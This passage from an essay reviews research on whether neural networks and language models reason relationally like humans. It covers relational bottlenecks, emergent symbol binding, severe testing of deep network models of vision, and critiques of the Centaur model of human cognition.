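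Puebla and colleagues anticipated this kind of answer in 2019. They argued that varied training covers the possible inputs so thoroughly that new cases fall between familiar ones, and the network only has to interpolate. This is a fair description of random codes, since new codes come from the same source as the old ones. Success with them is therefore not out-of-distribution generalization, even if each object is unfamiliar. But people also learn relations from very varied experience, so varied training hardly gives networks an unfair advantage.

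Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, take a middle position. They propose to build in a restriction and let the network learn the rest. A relational bottleneck lets information about how objects compare pass to the later stages of a network, but blocks information about the objects themselves. For the sequence dog, cat, dog, a network might compare every pair and pass on only this table of similarities:

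| | Dog | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Cat** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Dog** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Plane, car, plane gives exactly the same numbers, so anything the later stages learn about one sequence automatically applies to the other.

Unlike similarity, "larger than" is not symmetrical, so Webb and colleagues code the two objects differently before comparing them. Suppose the first object, of size x, has the code (x, 1), and the second, of size y, has the code (1, −y). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives x − y. For sizes 3 and 1, the answer is 2, and swapping the objects gives −2. The sign shows which object is larger, much as it does in DORA's comparison of magnitudes. One network of this type, the Abstractor, was faster than an ordinary transformer at learning to sort objects.

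The Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which Puebla and Bowers found to be comparing whole pictures, also has a relational bottleneck. In the tests that Webb and colleagues describe, it was the only one of seven networks to generalize well when training left out 95 of 100 objects. They regard its internal codes for roles as learned symbols, because the code for a role is the same whatever fills it. That consistency meets one of Puebla's requirements for a symbol-like representation. The network failed with off-centre shapes, however, which shows that a network can have such codes and still lack a useful way of detecting whether two shapes match.

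### Binding that emerges in training

Webb and colleagues accept that roles and fillers can also emerge in networks without a bottleneck if there is enough training data. Large language models now provide evidence of this. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues studied how these models continue patterns like ABA and identified three stages. Early layers turn words into abstract variables according to which words match, middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and later layers retrieve the word that goes with it. The variable works like a role and the word like its filler, although nobody designed the model to have either.

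Another 2025 study, *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, examines whether networks bind the parts of an object together, not whether they assign objects to roles. Yihao Li and colleagues could tell from a network's internal activity whether two patches of an image belonged to the same object, with over 90% accuracy. This binding was clear in networks trained with CLIP and much weaker in networks trained to classify labelled photographs. But Puebla and Bowers's tests had already shown that separating objects was not enough for relational reasoning.

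Thomas Griffiths and colleagues draw a broader conclusion in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, also from 2025. People's ability to combine ideas and learn quickly used to be some of the best evidence that the mind works with symbols. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this ability no longer shows that human thought is symbolic, because modern networks have similar abilities. They still think symbols are useful for describing the problems that minds have to solve, partly because networks usually learn from data produced by symbolic systems, such as languages.

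How these findings affect Puebla's view depends on whether he is claiming that relational reasoning needs symbol-like representations or that designers have to build them in.

The language-model study supports the claim that relational reasoning needs symbol-like representations, because a network that nobody designed to use variables used something close to them when it reasoned about abstract patterns. This also weakens the argument from Griffiths and colleagues, since a network's success is poor evidence against symbols if the network succeeds by using a version of them. However, finding such a mechanism in some successful networks does not show that every successful network must have one. The claim also needs a strict definition of "symbol-like", or its supporters could count almost any orderly internal code as confirmation. Puebla's two requirements, stable roles and reassignable fillers,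 are specific enough to test.

The strong claim that designers must build in the representations now looks wrong. Puebla and his co-authors did not quite make this claim, because DORA learns its roles, although its mechanisms for finding objects, comparing magnitudes and binding are built in. But in 2019 they did expect that solving the problem would "most likely" mean going beyond traditional network designs. Transformers partly support this expectation. Attention computes which parts to connect for each input, which a network with only fixed connections cannot do, and this may make binding easier to learn. Attention is clearly not sufficient, because the sequence-to-sequence network that Puebla tested also had it.

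The case for building in symbol-like structure is stronger if the aim is to explain how people learn. According to Webb and colleagues, young children typically learn relational tasks from fewer than about 20 examples, while standard networks need thousands, and language models train on far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which has a built-in separation of roles from fillers, can learn some patterns from as few as four examples.

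## What counts as evidence that an AI system thinks like a human

Step 5 of Puebla's argument is about what a high score can show, which depends on whether the claim is that a system performs well, predicts what people do, or works as the mind does.

Memory for digits shows how much these claims differ. Most people can repeat a list of about seven digits after hearing it once. A phone can repeat thousands, so it performs better than any person. A printed table of how often people fail at each length predicts human behaviour well, although it can't remember anything. Neither works like human memory. A model that did would fail at about the same lengths as people, and for the same reasons.

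### Severe tests

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, a 2023 paper that Puebla and Hummel co-wrote, complain that researchers often claim strong similarities between networks and people without testing those claims severely. The idea comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a model would probably fail if the claim made for it were false, so this probability has to be low:

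P(model passes the test | claim is false)

The model should also be likely to pass if the claim is true, since otherwise a failure would mean little.

A network's success on more objects of the same kind is weak evidence that it recognizes objects by how their parts are arranged, because a network that only checks which parts are present would also succeed. Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, describes a better test. People and networks learned categories that depended on the arrangement of parts, and both did well on new objects with the familiar arrangements. When the researchers kept the parts but changed the arrangement, for instance by moving the top part to the bottom, only the people changed their answers.

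### Good predictions from the wrong features

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues, again including Puebla and Hummel, apply this standard to the claim that deep networks are the best models of human object recognition. Much of the evidence for that claim comes from what they call prediction-based experiments. Researchers show a large, mixed set of images to a network and to people or monkeys, then calculate how well the network's responses predict those of the people or monkeys. Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision networks, works this way. It averages over all the images, even where the original experimenters deliberately varied one feature.

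An AI system can predict human behavior accurately without using the process that produces it in humans, just as a digital clock can perfectly predict the time shown on a mechanical clock without having its gears.

One common measure compares patterns of similarity. For every pair of images i and j, researchers measure the distance d(i, j) between a system's responses to the two, then correlate the distances in the network with those in the brain:

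score = correlation of d_network(i, j) with d_brain(i, j)

If a monkey's neurons respond similarly to cars and trucks but differently to faces, a network with the same pattern of similarities scores well, whatever produced the pattern. Marin Dujmović, one of the paper's authors, and colleagues exploited this. They added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, in a position that indicated the category, and a network learned to classify the photographs with the help of the patches. When they put the patches close together for categories that the monkeys' neurons treated as similar, the network matched the neurons about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs.

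In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing and measure the effect. If a picture combines the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, people call it a cat, while many networks label it an elephant. That result shows that these networks use texture to classify images, which no overall score can show.

The journal published 29 commentaries on the paper. Kellman and colleagues (2023), in *For deep networks, the whole equals the sum of the parts*, agreed that these networks do not encode abstract relations and proposed adding mechanisms to encode them. Many others objected. The commentary by Wichmann and colleagues (2023) has held up best. They found no convincing evidence that deep networks were unable in principle to overcome the failures. They pointed out that earlier networks coped badly with distorted images and relied on texture, while some newer ones handle many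 distortions as well as people do and rely more on shape. The later same-different results also fit their warning.

Bowers and colleagues replied that they had never proposed abandoning deep networks, and that improving them was the first of four approaches they had recommended. They added that controlled experiments had exposed the networks' reliance on texture. This is a good answer, because Wichmann's examples of progress are improved performance on the kind of test they had originally asked for.

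Love and Mok (2023) raised a different problem in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*. They objected to replacing networks that can recognize real objects with toy models judged against a list of laboratory findings, because psychologists already have many small models that each explain one effect, and these may never add up to an account of vision. Bowers and colleagues answered that every science breaks complex phenomena into parts, and that a model can handle photographs without explaining human vision. Love and Mok are right that breadth matters, but a network can recognize a wide range of photographs by their texture, so researchers still need to find out how it recognizes them.

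### Centaur

The same dispute has since moved from vision to the whole mind. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, reads what a participant has seen and done so far and predicts the next choice. If it gives probability p to the choice the person actually made, its loss is

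loss = −ln p

With two options, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. Giving the correct option a probability of 0.64 lowers the loss to 0.45. Centaur predicted choices better than existing cognitive models in almost every comparison, including for participants it had not been trained on, and had some success with new tasks.

In the main critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) call the collection of experiments a valuable resource but object to the conclusions. They argue that Centaur has not undergone severe tests, that it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and that even a model that behaved like a person would not necessarily explain anything.

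The first objection is that Binz's team measured how well Centaur predicted withheld data, not whether it would change its behaviour as people do when an experiment is altered. Bowers described two such alterations in a comment below Mayo's post. When he and his colleagues gave Centaur longer lists of digits, it could often recall 256 digits correctly. In a task where people respond to signals as fast as they can, it would respond accurately in one millisecond, or any other time they requested.

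The digit test is more damaging because Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur predicted people's performance on digit lists better than its rivals did, and psychologists vary list length to measure memory span. The reaction time is only a number that Centaur outputs, so it shows that nothing in the model ties speed to accuracy, but it doesn't measure how fast the model works.

*CogBattery* (2026), a set of tests comparing 54 language models with people, helps interpret the result. The models scored 75% on recalling lists of nine digits, while people scored 33%. When the task was to reverse a list of three, the models scored only 61% and people scored 96%. *CogBattery* warns that these figures do not measure memory capacity, because the digits remain in the model's input. Centaur can also copy the list from its input, whereas a person has to remember it, so the two are hardly doing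 the same task.

Bowers says that *Nature* declined to publish the critique. In a letter he quotes, the editor wrote that "the authors have acknowledged that Centaur is not a theory" and that it should not be expected to match people in extreme situations. Bowers replied that it is not extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory. The editor's second-hand account is the nearest thing to an answer from Centaur's authors. If it is accurate, they do not claim that Centaur explains how people think, and the remaining disagreement is about how far its predictions can be trusted.

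Binz and colleagues partly answer the third objection, since they used Centaur to improve a theory. They compared Centaur's fit with that of a simple, readable model of how people make decisions, which another AI system had proposed. On a measure where lower is better, the simple model scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. Centaur's better fit meant that people's choices contained regularities the simple model had missed, and the researchers could look for them in the choices that only Centaur predicted. Centaur's predictions are useful here, but the explanation has to come from the simple model.

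### Removing the instructions

If Centaur predicts choices by understanding the task, it should do much worse without a description of the task. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on four tasks. In one of them, people decide whether to plant trees with different amounts of leaves and branches in two gardens. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, or removed everything except the past choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. (News coverage by Live Science, *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, describes the order as "Please choose option A".)

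Centaur still beat the specialized cognitive models on all four tasks without the instructions, and even with the false ones. With only the past choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding instructions. But it did best with the original text in every case, so it was using some of the information they removed.

The false instruction is a weaker test than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the text showed that participants were not pressing J every time. A person asked to predict a participant's next choice would also ignore the instruction.

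Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a larger version in August 2026, with 27 experiments and eight smaller models that they had trained on Centaur's data. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change:

R = (ln k − loss with altered text) / (ln k − loss with original text)

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing. R is 1 if the loss is zero and 0 if the model does no better than chance.

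| What the model could read | R |
|---|---|
| Original text | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with placeholders such as "a shape" for what people saw and the feedback they got | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions did little harm, as Liu and Ding had found. Hiding what participants saw and what they were told afterwards did a lot of harm, so these models can't have been relying on past choices alone. But the negative values suggest that missing information caused only part of the damage. A model that only lacked information could assign equal probability to every option and score 0. To score below 0, it has to be confidently wrong, probably because the placeholder text looked so unlike its training data.

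Oh and Gobet also tested their models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. All 14 models they had trained on human data beat the best model without that training on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Much of what the models had gained from human data therefore failed to carry over, just as the image networks' skill failed to carry over to new shapes. Oh and Gobet recommend their models for estimating how predictable people's choices are, and only in the kinds of experiment the models have trained on. They do not regard the models as theories of cognition.

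Improving a model's performance can even make it worse at predicting people. In May 2026, members of Centaur's team reported in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues) that the extra training which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant consistently makes it behave less like people. The effect is larger in newer models.

### Relational tests of language models

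Puebla and Bowers drew the shapes for their same-different training, so they knew that filled shapes were a new kind of input. Nobody can be as sure that an input is new to a large language model. Companies often keep the training data secret, and even an open collection is too large for anyone to list every form in which a puzzle appears. It is also hard to say what would count as an input "generated differently" from text that millions of people wrote for different reasons.

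Invented words solve part of the problem. If a grandmother is older than a mother and the mother is older than a baby, a model can tell who is oldest without using the stated relations. It has to use them when told that Vok is older than Dap and Dap is older than Mun. However, only the names are new, while the phrase "older than" and the form of the question are still familiar.

Language models now do well on this kind of test. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. They gave each model two statements about three people or things and asked about a relation that neither statement mentioned. The problems covered family trees, orderings, interactions such as those in biology, and equivalence. Models with more than about ten billion adjustable weights generally answered correctly without examples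 or extra training, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that four models generally did well on several thousand problems with nonsense words, even when the statements came in a random order.

Qin and colleagues also looked beyond scores. They gave a model the statements that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, then replaced its internal activity for the first "Beth" with its activity for "Eve" from a story about another family, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. Eve had taken Beth's role without keeping her own mother from the other story. This is a much more severe test of whether a model separates roles from fillers than a list of correct answers, since a model that stored "daughter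 of Daisy" as part of Eve would have failed.

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) posed puzzles such as "if a b becomes a c, what does j k become?" and then similar ones with Greek letters and a list of symbols. Children and adults transferred the skill easily, but the language models did not. The models tested probably predate the strongest ones of late 2026, so this result may already be out of date.

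The two results are compatible. Qin's problems state the relation in ordinary English and change the names, whereas Stevenson's require the solver to find a relation and apply it within an unfamiliar ordering. A model could easily have learned to handle new names without being able to solve Stevenson's problems. Giving both tasks to the same current models would show whether the difference in results comes from the tasks or from the age of the models.

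In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, so they can reach results that were not in their training data. But a proof can be correct whether or not its author reasons like a human, so these successes do not show that the systems use human-like mechanisms.

### Bees and ducklings

Some animals with brains very different from ours also pass same-different tests. Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported in 2001 that honeybees could learn to choose whatever matched a sample and then apply the rule to new stimuli, including those perceived through another sense. In 2016 Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik reported that ducklings that had imprinted on a pair of matching objects preferred to follow new matching pairs. Passing such a test therefore does little to show that a network thinks like a human.

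The objection is correct, but it counts against people who would treat passing the test as proof of human-likeness. Puebla and Bowers mostly treat failing it as evidence against a network. Bees' success does make it harder to argue that passing requires anything as elaborate as human symbolic thought, because a simple mechanism for detecting a match might be enough. Evidence for human-likeness has to come from harder tasks, such as judging relations between relations, and from details like which mistakes a system makes and how many examples it needs.

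### Consequences for evaluators

In their joint papers, Puebla and his co-authors ask researchers to use unfamiliar stimuli and several tasks. They also recommend changing one factor at a time, looking at the effect of each change instead of an overall average, and giving differences between networks and people as much attention as similarities.

The evidence also supports other testing practices, though Puebla has not proposed them. Evaluators of language models can generate new names and symbols for every test, so that a model cannot have seen the answers. They should score performance on new names separately from performance on new kinds of problem, because success with one is weak evidence of success with the other. As with the image tests, people should get the same examples and instructions as the model.

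Before using a model like Centaur in place of human participants, researchers should compare it with an ordinary language model on experiments it was not trained on, and check that it shows the known human limits that matter to their study. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a system can do a job can ignore whether it is human-like, but still has to test it on the unfamiliar inputs it is likely to receive in that job.
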